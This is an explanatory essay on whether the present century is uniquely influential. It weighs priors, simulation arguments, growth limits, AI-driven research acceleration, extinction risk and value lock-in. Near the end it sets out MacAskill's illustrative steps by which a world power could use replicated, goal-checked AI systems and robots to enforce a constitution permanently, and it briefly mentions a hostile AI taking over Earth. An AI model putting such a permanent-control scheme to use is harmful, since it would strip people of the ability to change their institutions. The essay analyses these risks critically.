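Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that most of the coincidence comes from living so early rather than from being influential. He supposed that about a tenth of all people who have ever lived are alive now. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a random person has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion, and a 1 in 100 trillion chance of being alive today. Living in the most influential century would then be only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

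Anyone who expects a vast future must already accept the larger coincidence, which is that we live so early. The evidence for this is ordinary and includes census records, skeletons and the fact that nobody has settled other stars. If this evidence can overcome odds of trillions to one, we need much less evidence to conclude that early people have unusual influence. Shlegeris thinks their influence is plausible anyway, because a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread across many stars.

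He also noticed that the base-rate argument counts against MacAskill's advice to invest. If savings can grow for thousands of years, the earliest savers have a far better opportunity to do good than nearly anyone who comes later, which would make us as special as the hinge claim does.

MacAskill agreed that our early date, together with facts such as rapid economic growth, justifies an enormous update. In the 2019 essay, he had already put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he called these figures "very made-up and very unstable". Reaching them from his prior of 1 in 100,000 requires a Bayes factor between 100 and 1,000. If informal arguments can raise the probability this much, it is unclear why they could not raise it further.

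MacAskill has since changed his mind about some of the evidence. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said he now took the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years "really quite seriously", and that rapid technological change might soon follow. If such AI could lock in values permanently, as some philosophers believe, this would be a strong reason to move away from the prior, though it would not show that the prior was wrong.

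### Could we be living in a simulation?

If being early is so improbable, perhaps we are living later, in a simulation of an early period. A future civilisation with enormous computing power might simulate its past in such detail that the simulated people were conscious and could not tell that they were simulated. If it ran 1,000 simulations of our century, each with as many people as the original, only 1 in 1,001 people with experiences like ours would be living in the real century.

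MacAskill's essay connects this idea to the hinge claim. Historians write far more about the Industrial Revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia, and future civilisations would probably be similarly interested in the most decisive period of their past. So the more decisive our time looks, the more likely it is to be a simulation.

If we accepted this, the hinge claim could still be true of the original twenty-first century, but it would be false of us. Our future would probably be short, since whoever ran the simulation could stop it at any time. Extending our future might achieve little, because they could have run another simulation instead. Signs that our time is decisive would then do little to raise the probability that it is both decisive and real, which is the probability that matters for our choices.

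MacAskill was reluctant to draw this conclusion and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge claim were weak. But a commenter on *Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?* agrees that most people who believe they live at the hinge of history are in short-lived simulations, and cites the writer Brian Tomasik's view that this is a reason to give slightly more weight to short-term effects. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) includes simulation arguments among the ideas that could undermine the most straightforward case for prioritizing the long-term future.

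Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2019 discussion, replied that simulations need not change what we should do. In his example, people at the real hinge can influence 10⁶⁰ future people, and 10⁵⁰ simulations contain copies of them who can affect only their own lives. Any one of these people has roughly a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being real. Multiplying that chance by 10⁶⁰ gives an expected influence over 10 billion people, compared with one person if they are simulated, so their decision should still depend mainly on the possibility that they are real. Shulman allowed that this conclusion might change if most of the value in history lay inside simulations.

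His numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the long-run future can still be important even if we are very probably simulated, provided a real person could achieve enough. A further weakness of the simulation argument is that everything we know about computers and physics comes from the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, we have less reason to trust what it suggests about the civilisation running it.

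### Which prior for which question?

These priors differ by many orders of magnitude partly because they answer different questions.

| Question | Suitable prior | Value in the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| Is a person from an unknown time among the million most influential of 100 trillion? | The same chance for everyone | 1 in 100 million |
| Is this the most influential century of all that remain, if humanity may die out? | Expected value of 1/N | 4.65 percent, with a 1 percent extinction risk per century |
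| Will something settle the long-run future this century, if nothing has yet? | A chance per century | 1 percent, by assumption |
| Is this the most influential of the next ten centuries? | The same chance for each century | 10 percent |

The question about the next ten centuries matters most to someone deciding whether to give money now or invest it. MacAskill considers this version because donors may be unable to pass money on for much longer than 1,000 years. He still thinks it unlikely that our time is the best one, and notes that the main reasons for thinking the present unusual would apply equally to the next few centuries. This objection is fair, but it does not concern the trillions of people who may live after that.

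For the hinge claim, a prior of 1 in 100 million is too low for people who know that they live early. A prior between 1 in several thousand and a few percent is easier to defend for the present century, and the choice within that range depends mainly on whether anything could have settled the future in earlier centuries. MacAskill's warning about false alarms matters greatly within this range. If people at ordinary times have a 1 percent chance of finding convincing evidence that their own time is decisive, such evidence raises a prior of 1 in 3,000 to about 3 percent and a prior of 1 percent to 50 percent. If false alarms are ten times as common, the 50 percent falls to 9 percent.

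## Do rapid growth and an unsettled galaxy show that the present is exceptional?

The world economy is growing far faster than it did for nearly all of the human past, and the galaxy seems to be empty apart from us. Both facts are fairly easy to check, so they are less likely to be false alarms. Some writers conclude from them that we live at an extraordinary time.

### Why present growth cannot last

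The world economy has grown by a few percent a year throughout living memory. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that this growth cannot continue for another 10,000 years. An economy that doubles every 15 years would double 667 times in that period and become about 10²⁰⁰ times larger. Hanson, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, compares this with the roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms in our galaxy.

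The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, reached the same conclusion from slower growth of 2 percent a year. In 10,000 years the economy would grow by a factor of

1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁶.

With 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, every atom would have to support 10¹⁶ economies the size of today's. MacAskill counts only the atoms within 10,000 light-years of the Earth, because nobody could travel further in 10,000 years. There are fewer than 10⁶⁷ of those, so each would have to support at least 10¹⁹ economies. Even if we could use the whole galaxy, growth at 2 percent would require more than one of today's economies per atom after about 8,200 years. Energy might run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, we would need the entire output of the sun within 1,400 years and of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

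The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accepted virtual goods in place of real ones, he saw no reason growth could not continue forever in simulations. Hanson doubted that anyone would value virtual experiences highly enough. Toby Ord argued in 2009 that even if a region of space can hold only finitely many distinguishable states, we do not know how high a limit this puts on the economy. His argument also appears in a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*.

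These objections change the date less than one might expect. If the true limit were 10³⁰ times higher than one economy the size of today's per atom, growth at 2 percent a year would reach it only about 3,500 years later.

The period of rapid growth is therefore short compared with a long future. Karnofsky estimates that the twentieth and twenty-first centuries are the two fastest-growing so far and will probably be among the 80 or so fastest ever. If humanity lasts another billion years, 8,200 years of such growth would be less than one part in 100,000 of that time. There could be more fast centuries if civilisation repeatedly collapsed and recovered, since each collapse would make room for new growth.

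### Sudden steps or steady acceleration?

Growth might also speed up before it reaches any limit. How likely this is depends partly on how it sped up in the past.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) proposed that the economy usually grows at a steady rate and has switched to a much faster one only a few times. Hanson used estimates of total world output going back 2 million years. For most of that period, these are population estimates, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Three modes of growth fitted the series well.

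| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 CE |

In this model the change from farming to industry is gradual, which is why the economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He also included an earlier mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Counting that mode, each one grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before it. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every one to two weeks.

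Hanson used the amount of growth during earlier modes to estimate when this might happen. One method gave 1976 or 1996, both already past, and another gave 2067 or 2075. The forecast is little more than a suggestion, because it rests on only three transitions, the first of which was from growing brains to growing populations.

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population. On this curve, as in Kremer's later model, each doubling took half as long as the last, and the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The doubling time was always about half the time remaining before that date. It was about 30 years in 1960, and according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), it should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the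 end of 2025. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His model allowed for random shocks such as plagues and wars. When he fitted it to estimates of output for 10,000 BCE to 2019, it implied that output would become infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

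Roodman explains the acceleration with an example. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, education and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment and education produce twice as much, and better technology doubles this again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from 2 to 6. All the inputs have tripled, so output grows by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36. Growth speeds up because everyone can use a new idea at once, whereas only a few people can use a given machine.

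Roodman treats the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. He does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, output exploded and then crashed almost immediately.

### How good is the evidence for acceleration?

The early figures are uncertain. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Even the population estimate for 1 CE could be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to reverse the apparent trend in population growth. If there were 5 million people in 8000 BCE, 300 million in 1 CE and 450 million in 1500, annual growth slowed from about 0.05 percent before 1 CE to 0.03 percent after it. If there were only 150 million in 1 CE, growth instead rose from 0.04 to 0.07 percent.

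Specialists admit that the data on long-run growth are poor. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data on the foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor". In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modeled long-run growth wrote that the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to an informal debate.

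The data for recent decades are much better, and they count against continued acceleration. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Von Foerster's curve stayed close to the real population until about 1993, then failed because people chose to have fewer children. Economic growth since 1990 has also been slower and steadier than Open Philanthropy's model predicts. The trend line in Roodman's paper reaches $500 trillion in 2037. World output was $74 trillion in 2019, so it would have to grow by about 11 percent a year to reach that.

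Hanson's model has a similar difficulty. It implies that the economy's doubling time should have been shrinking from 15 years towards 6.3, but the economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* reports that economists' long-range projections mostly show growth declining further. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* considers it unclear whether to give more weight to the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

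The evidence shows that growth is now exceptionally fast. The economy is growing at about 3 percent a year, some 40 times faster than in Hanson's farming era, and no plausible error in the ancient population figures could explain such a large difference. But the evidence is too weak to show that growth will accelerate again, let alone when.

### An empty galaxy

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky also uses a timeline of the galaxy to argue that our position is extraordinary whether or not growth speeds up. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and as far as we can tell nobody has settled the galaxy. A spacecraft travelling at the speed of a fast one that people have already built would take about 1.4 billion years to reach the galaxy's outer edge. If people start to expand soon, we are living at the start of a fairly brief change from an almost lifeless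 galaxy to a populated one, and the populated galaxy might then last for tens of billions of years.

This seems too remarkable to be true, so Karnofsky considers two less dramatic views. On the "conservative" view, our descendants will settle the galaxy, but only after 500 or even 100,000 years. On a 1,000-pixel-wide chart of the whole timeline, each pixel would represent about 15 million years, so even the longer delay would be invisible. People alive now would still be among the first of an enormous number of people.

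On the "skeptical" view, nobody will ever settle the galaxy. Interstellar travel may be too difficult, humanity may die out first, or people may decide not to go. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 percent, but thinks that calling them overwhelmingly likely would take remarkable confidence about technology and human choices. He calls every available view "wild" because settling the galaxy looks feasible, yet nobody has done it. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, as it would be if our evolution required several hard steps.

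Karnofsky is right that a remarkable conclusion can be true, but the skeptical view is less strange than he suggests. Extinction is common among species, and a technology can be possible in principle without ever becoming practical. The strangeness of our situation also doesn't make any particular forecast more probable, so claims about this century need to be supported by evidence specific to it.

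The gap is clearest in the conservative view, which has almost the same timeline as Karnofsky's own view, but in which the decisive decisions might be 100,000 years away. His conclusion refers to choices made in the next 100,000 years "or even this century", a very large difference for a donor. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds to readers who said they would worry about the limits to growth in a few thousand years. He explains that he tries to think like an observer who is billions of years old. This perspective is useful for understanding how unusual our era is, but not for identifying which part of it matters most.

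### Living on one planet

MacAskill discusses a related argument that people may have unusual influence while they all live on one planet. A single catastrophe can reach everyone. So can a persuasive idea or a new institution, because people anywhere on Earth can talk to each other almost instantly. If our descendants spread across the galaxy, a message would take about 100,000 years to cross it, and no government or movement could respond to events everywhere.

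The prospect of people spreading across many planets is a good reason to expect less influence in the far future, but it does not distinguish us from our ancestors, who also lived on one planet for 300,000 years. However, the planet's inhabitants have all been in contact for only a few centuries. In 1400, Tasmanians and Europeans could not have affected each other.

The period in which all people are close enough to communicate quickly could last much longer than it has so far. Radio signals between Mars and the Earth take less than half an hour, so distance would not seriously divide people until they settled other stars. If that takes 5,000 years, the argument applies equally to each of the next 50 centuries.

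### From fast growth to influence

Every century is extreme in some way, so rapid growth alone does not show that people today have unusual influence. The most plausible further argument is that growth brings new technologies, some of which may have permanent effects. If inventions arrive 40 times faster, a century will contain many more opportunities to prevent a disaster or to set the rules for a new technology.

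MacAskill gives this argument and the single-planet argument some weight, but does not think they show that ours is the most influential time. An example helps to explain why. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential century in all of history falls within the period of rapid growth, and that this period lasts 82 centuries. If each of them is equally likely to be the one, the chance for ours is

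0.1 / 82 ≈ 0.12 percent.

The chance is about 1 in 800, which is 12,000 times higher than the prior of 1 in 10 million we would get by treating all the centuries in a billion years alike. Growth is thus strong evidence that our century matters more than a typical one, though the chance is still low. If rapid growth stops after another 500 years, the chance rises to about 2 percent.

Growth can also reduce influence. MacAskill points out that rapid change makes long-term plans more likely to fail. If half of all plans failed each time the economy doubled, 93 percent would survive for a century with a doubling time of 909 years, as in Hanson's farming era, but only 3 percent would with a doubling time of 20 years. Someone who founded a monastery in 800 could reasonably expect people to live much the same way a century later, which nobody who founds an institution today can expect. Rapid growth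 gives people more to decide but makes most of their decisions less durable. It increases their influence over the distant future only if some decisions can survive the changes that follow, for example through a lock-in.

### A century of progress in a decade

The arguments so far apply to thousands of years. People now cite AI as the reason to single out the next few decades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

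The argument starts with the supply of research. The total effort of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. The research that AI systems could do has been growing about 25-fold a year, because developers have been adding computing capacity (about 2.5 times as much each year) and getting more research from the same capacity (about 10 times as much). This growth hardly affects the total while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but it dominates once AI does as much as people. If each supplies one unit of research, the total is 2. A year later people supply 1.04 units and AI supplies 25, so the total has grown 13-fold instead of by 4 percent.

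Progress grows more slowly than research effort because easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that are hard to speed up. They think research effort by AI will probably match human research effort within 20 years. Even in their conservative scenario, it then grows 10 million-fold over the next decade.

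The weakest step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is from more thinking to faster technological progress. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many researchers analyse it. They reply that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and that AI could design better experiments in other fields. This makes very fast progress likely in some subjects, but it is less convincing for farming, construction or medicine, where most of the work is physical. Much of the progress in those fields depends on how quickly robots improve.

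If they are right, the main difficulty will be making decisions in time. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. A compressed century would contain many important decisions, but people might have too little time to make them well. In MacAskill's terms, it could be pivotal without being especially influential.

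This gives people a reason to act before the acceleration begins. Some preparations, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will benefit most from the technology. If so, the years just before the acceleration could be more influential than the acceleration itself.

### Has the acceleration begun?

AI research seems to have sped up. For eleven weeks in 2026, independent evaluators examined internal records at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, for well-specified tasks, the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

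Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main statistical estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and they tentatively attribute about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

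Figures from OpenAI, another leading developer, show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's models after the first stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and it falls as predictions improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

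A less dramatic explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, which would produce a sudden improvement even if research had not sped up. Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The OpenAI figures are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than the sevenfold change suggests. The Anthropic assessment is better evidence, because it measures performance on tasks and considers several possible causes.

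Even a lasting doubling at one company would be far from a century of progress in a decade, which requires technology as a whole to advance ten times faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of change to come first, since AI research consists largely of work that AI can do.

World economic growth has not visibly accelerated yet. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and it forecast about the same for 2026. This is well within the range Karnofsky gives for normal years, from slightly below zero to about 7 percent. Steady growth so far is only weak evidence against a later acceleration, because new technologies usually take years to affect output. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories.

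If AI brings a century of progress in a decade, growth should eventually rise well above 7 percent. If growth is still near 3 percent in the 2040s, after AI has matched human researchers, the case for singling out these decades will be much weaker. The case for regarding the next few thousand years as unusual will remain, because it depends only on the limits to growth and on how long people stay on one planet.

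## Can choices made now still matter thousands or millions of years from now?

If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, people will have to make many decisions quickly. The decade would be decisive only if some of those decisions had lasting effects, which most decisions do not have. Physical effects are the easiest to predict over very long periods.

### Delaying the next ice age

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long after people emit it. Once emissions stop, the oceans and land will absorb up to about 60 percent of the total, and the concentration will fall sharply over the first thousand years. Rock weathering will remove the rest much more slowly.

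The remaining gas could delay the next ice age, which will begin when northern summers are too weak to melt all the snow from the winter before. The more carbon dioxide the air contains, the weaker the summers have to be. Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues, in *Timing of a future glaciation in view of anthropogenic climate change*, use a rule in which ice sheets start to spread once carbon dioxide, in parts per million, falls below

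280 × e^((465 − S)/75),

where S is the peak summer sunlight at 65° north, in watts per square metre. The threshold is now about 235 parts per million, and the air contains about 420.

In one study's preferred simulation, the next ice age would begin in about 50,000 years without human influence. The 500 billion tonnes of carbon emitted so far, by the study's estimate, would probably not change that date, but another 500 billion would delay it by 50,000 years. At today's rate, people will emit that much in roughly half a century.

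The dates are uncertain, partly because nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide volcanoes supply. If they supply about a quarter more than in the preferred simulation, the next ice age would begin in about 126,000 years without human emissions, and the emissions so far would delay it to 170,000 years from now. UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists match Earth's ice age cycles with orbital shifts* (2025) describes a study of past ice ages that puts the start only 10,000 years away without human emissions. Kaufhold and colleagues generally expect an ice age within 200,000 years, even if total emissions reach ten times those so far. The effect of our emissions could therefore last many times longer than recorded history has, but 200,000 years is at most 1/5,000 of the time complex life has left, which is a billion years or more.

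### Lost species and a rejected epoch

If people caused a mass extinction, its effects would outlast any change they make to the climate. After past mass extinctions, the number of species usually took several million years to recover, and in some cases about 10 million. No known coral reefs formed for nearly 10 million years after the largest extinction, 252 million years ago. The lost species never came back. Mammals took over many of the dinosaurs' ways of life, and one line of mammals led to us. People have not yet caused losses on that scale.

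Geologists recently considered whether human effects are large enough to end the Holocene. A working group proposed a new epoch, the Anthropocene, beginning in about 1950, with mud from Crawford Lake in Canada as its reference point. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. *The Anthropocene*, the official account by the International Union of Geological Sciences, describes three main objections. Farming and early industry had changed the planet long before 1950. The new epoch would so far be shorter than a human lifetime, whereas other geological time units last for thousands or millions of years. And human effects began at different times in different places, so no single date marks their start.

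Critics of the proposal preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, like the rise of oxygen, which also has no formal unit of its own. Jan Zalasiewicz, who chaired the subcommission and declined to vote, told AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, that the opponents had largely ignored the sediment evidence. Eos, an Earth science magazine, reports a heated dispute over whether the vote had followed the rules, but the union upheld the vote.

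In The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch*, the environmental scientist Erle Ellis explains that the main objection was to a date too recent to cover earlier human changes to the planet. The vote was therefore not a finding that human effects will fade. A vote in favour would not have shown that the present is decisive either, because plutonium from bomb tests can stay detectable in a lake bed for about 100,000 years without affecting anyone's life.

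### The time of perils

Human extinction would be permanent, like that of any other species. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations on many planets go through a *time of perils*, when they know enough science to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power. In his view, some die out and the others reach safety.

Toby Ord takes a similar view of the present. In 2020 he estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Earlier estimates were higher. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 percent chance of collapsing by 2100, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by then.

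More systematic forecasts are lower. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 1 percent. Months of debate between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer. Ord's figure is higher partly because he also counts disasters that people would survive. The tournament also took place before most of the recent progress in AI. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so these numbers are informed opinions.

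The difference between them matters in practice. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the value of funding science if new technology brings on a time of perils. With the superforecasters' figures, the estimate was practically the same whether the dangerous period began in one year or in fifteen.

### Why high risk does not make the present decisive

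The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that reducing the risk of extinction is often no more valuable when the risk is higher.

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v, and that in every century there is the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. Adding up the value of each future century, multiplied by the chance of getting through it, gives

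v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 percent, the expected future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people can remove a tenth of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20 percent, this raises their chance of surviving the century from 80 to 82 percent. Surviving is worth 5v, because survivors gain v from this century and an expected 4v from later ones. The effort is therefore worth 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v.

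If the risk were 2 percent, surviving would be worth 50v, but removing a tenth of the risk would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. The gain would again be 0.1v. In general, removing a fraction f of the risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk doesn't change the value of removing it, because when risk is higher there is more to remove but a shorter future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

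Thorstad tries several ways to avoid this result. If we compare reductions of one percentage point instead of one tenth, the effort is less valuable when risk is high, with a gain of 0.05v at a risk of 20 percent and 0.5v at 2 percent. If each century is worth more than the last, for example because the population is growing, the gains are larger but still greatest when risk is low. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at 20 percent and 5v at 2 percent. Reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century would not help much either, since it would be worth 0.56v at a risk of 20 percent.

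If the risk stays constant, our century is also ordinary, because people in every later century would have the same opportunity to gain f × v, provided anyone was still alive. The risk can make our time pivotal only if the risk later falls.

Suppose the risk stays at 20 percent for N centuries and then drops to a lower level. If V is the expected value of the future for people who have reached safety, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

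f × v × (1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed f × v. The second part is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, which can be much larger. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. If risk does not fall in later centuries, that value is always 0.1v.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
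|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Our century can be decisive only if the danger soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day. Protecting themselves is well worth the effort if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

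The middle row of the table uses a later risk of 0.1 percent per century, which is about the upper limit on natural extinction risk that we can infer from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived. That row therefore describes a future in which people have eliminated nearly all the dangers they created.

Thorstad's mathematics is correct, but constant risk is an odd assumption for anyone who thinks the present risk is 20 percent a century. If the risk had been that high throughout recorded history, the chance of surviving until now would have been about 1 in 140,000. The risk must have risen recently, so it can change. Even a small chance that it will fall makes reducing risk now much more valuable. If there is a 10 percent chance that it drops to 0.1 percent after two centuries, and otherwise it stays at 20 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 1.7v on average. This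 is 17 times as much as under constant risk, but far from astronomical.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan and Ord hope that people will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that even large improvements in these virtues would not lower the risk of extinction enough. A country with 5 percent of the world's people may already care about its own citizens. A united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as strong a reason to prevent extinction, but the risk has to fall by far more than that. This comparison is rough, because a united world might also remove the danger of nuclear war altogether. But neither Sagan nor Ord explains why people would become so much wiser so soon.

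Economic growth provides a more precise argument. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they should spend more on safety. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk first rises with consumption, then falls towards zero as safety spending grows. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it fits the main dangers. The risks from engineered diseases and AI come from new technology rather than high consumption. Safety research can also create risks, for example if a device for deflecting asteroids were used to direct one at the Earth.

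The model also assumes that people spend the best possible amount on safety, but in reality each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out another obstacle, which is that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the distant future, including in preventing extinction. A very dangerous society might therefore stay dangerous because its people see little point in planning ahead. Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, are more hopeful. One expects people to keep spending on survival until further reductions in risk cost more than they are worth. How low the risk would then be depends on how valuable they think the future could be.

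Sagan's other hope was that people would settle space. Settlements far apart would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 for the century, compared with 1 in 6 for all causes together. How much settlements would reduce the total risk therefore depends mostly on whether a human-made disaster could reach all of them. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about 1 in 10 million. But if there were also a 1 percent chance of a disaster that spread to all of them, the total risk would be at least 1 percent. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could very likely reach Mars too. Settlements around other stars might have years of warning, but people are unlikely to found many of them within the next few centuries.

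None of these arguments shows that risk will fall quickly, but together they make it reasonable to give that outcome some probability, perhaps well above 10 percent, because people do learn to control some dangers. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by putting a single authority in control of the world. Such an authority might prevent extinction, but it could also make its rule permanent.

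### Could values or institutions become permanent?

William MacAskill, whose doubts about the hinge claim appeared earlier, now thinks that lasting control is fairly likely to become possible this century. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he defines lock-in broadly, counting a feature of society as locked in once its long-run outcome becomes much less uncertain than it was before. The feature may still change. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might look quite different a million years later and still reflect that country's victory over its rival.

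Empires and moral codes have always changed, but MacAskill argues that this change could end. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. Societies have changed partly because rulers die, cannot fully control what the next generation believes, and cannot ensure that institutions will keep following their wishes. He thinks AI could remove all these limits.

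His main example is a world power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the system control over military and police robots, or designs all such robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
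4. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check whether they still have the same goals.

The last step has no equivalent in human institutions. American judges, for example, argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant because they cannot ask the framers.

Permanent rule would not require much force. If most future minds are digital, their makers may be able to choose what those minds want, so a dictator could create a population that sincerely approved of the regime. Rulers could also live indefinitely if their ageing were halted or if they existed as digital copies.

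Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rules for claiming resources in space among the issues people should start settling before AI speeds up progress.

MacAskill adds that rulers could secure permanent control in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. If the risk is 10 percent in the first stage and halves in each later one, the government has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the government has a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 stages, which would take about 10 million years. If the risk is instead 1 percent every year, the chance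 of lasting even 1,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. Lock-in therefore requires the government's yearly risk of losing power to keep falling.

There are good reasons to doubt that the plan would work. It depends on giving an AI system exactly the intended goal and verifying that later versions still have it, which nobody can yet do reliably. A rule written today would have to apply to situations nobody has imagined, and interpreting it would leave room for change. Rival powers could interfere, unless one had already won or all had signed an enforceable treaty. MacAskill also expects disruption to end partly because people will eventually have invented almost everything that can be invented, and we do not know how far away that is.

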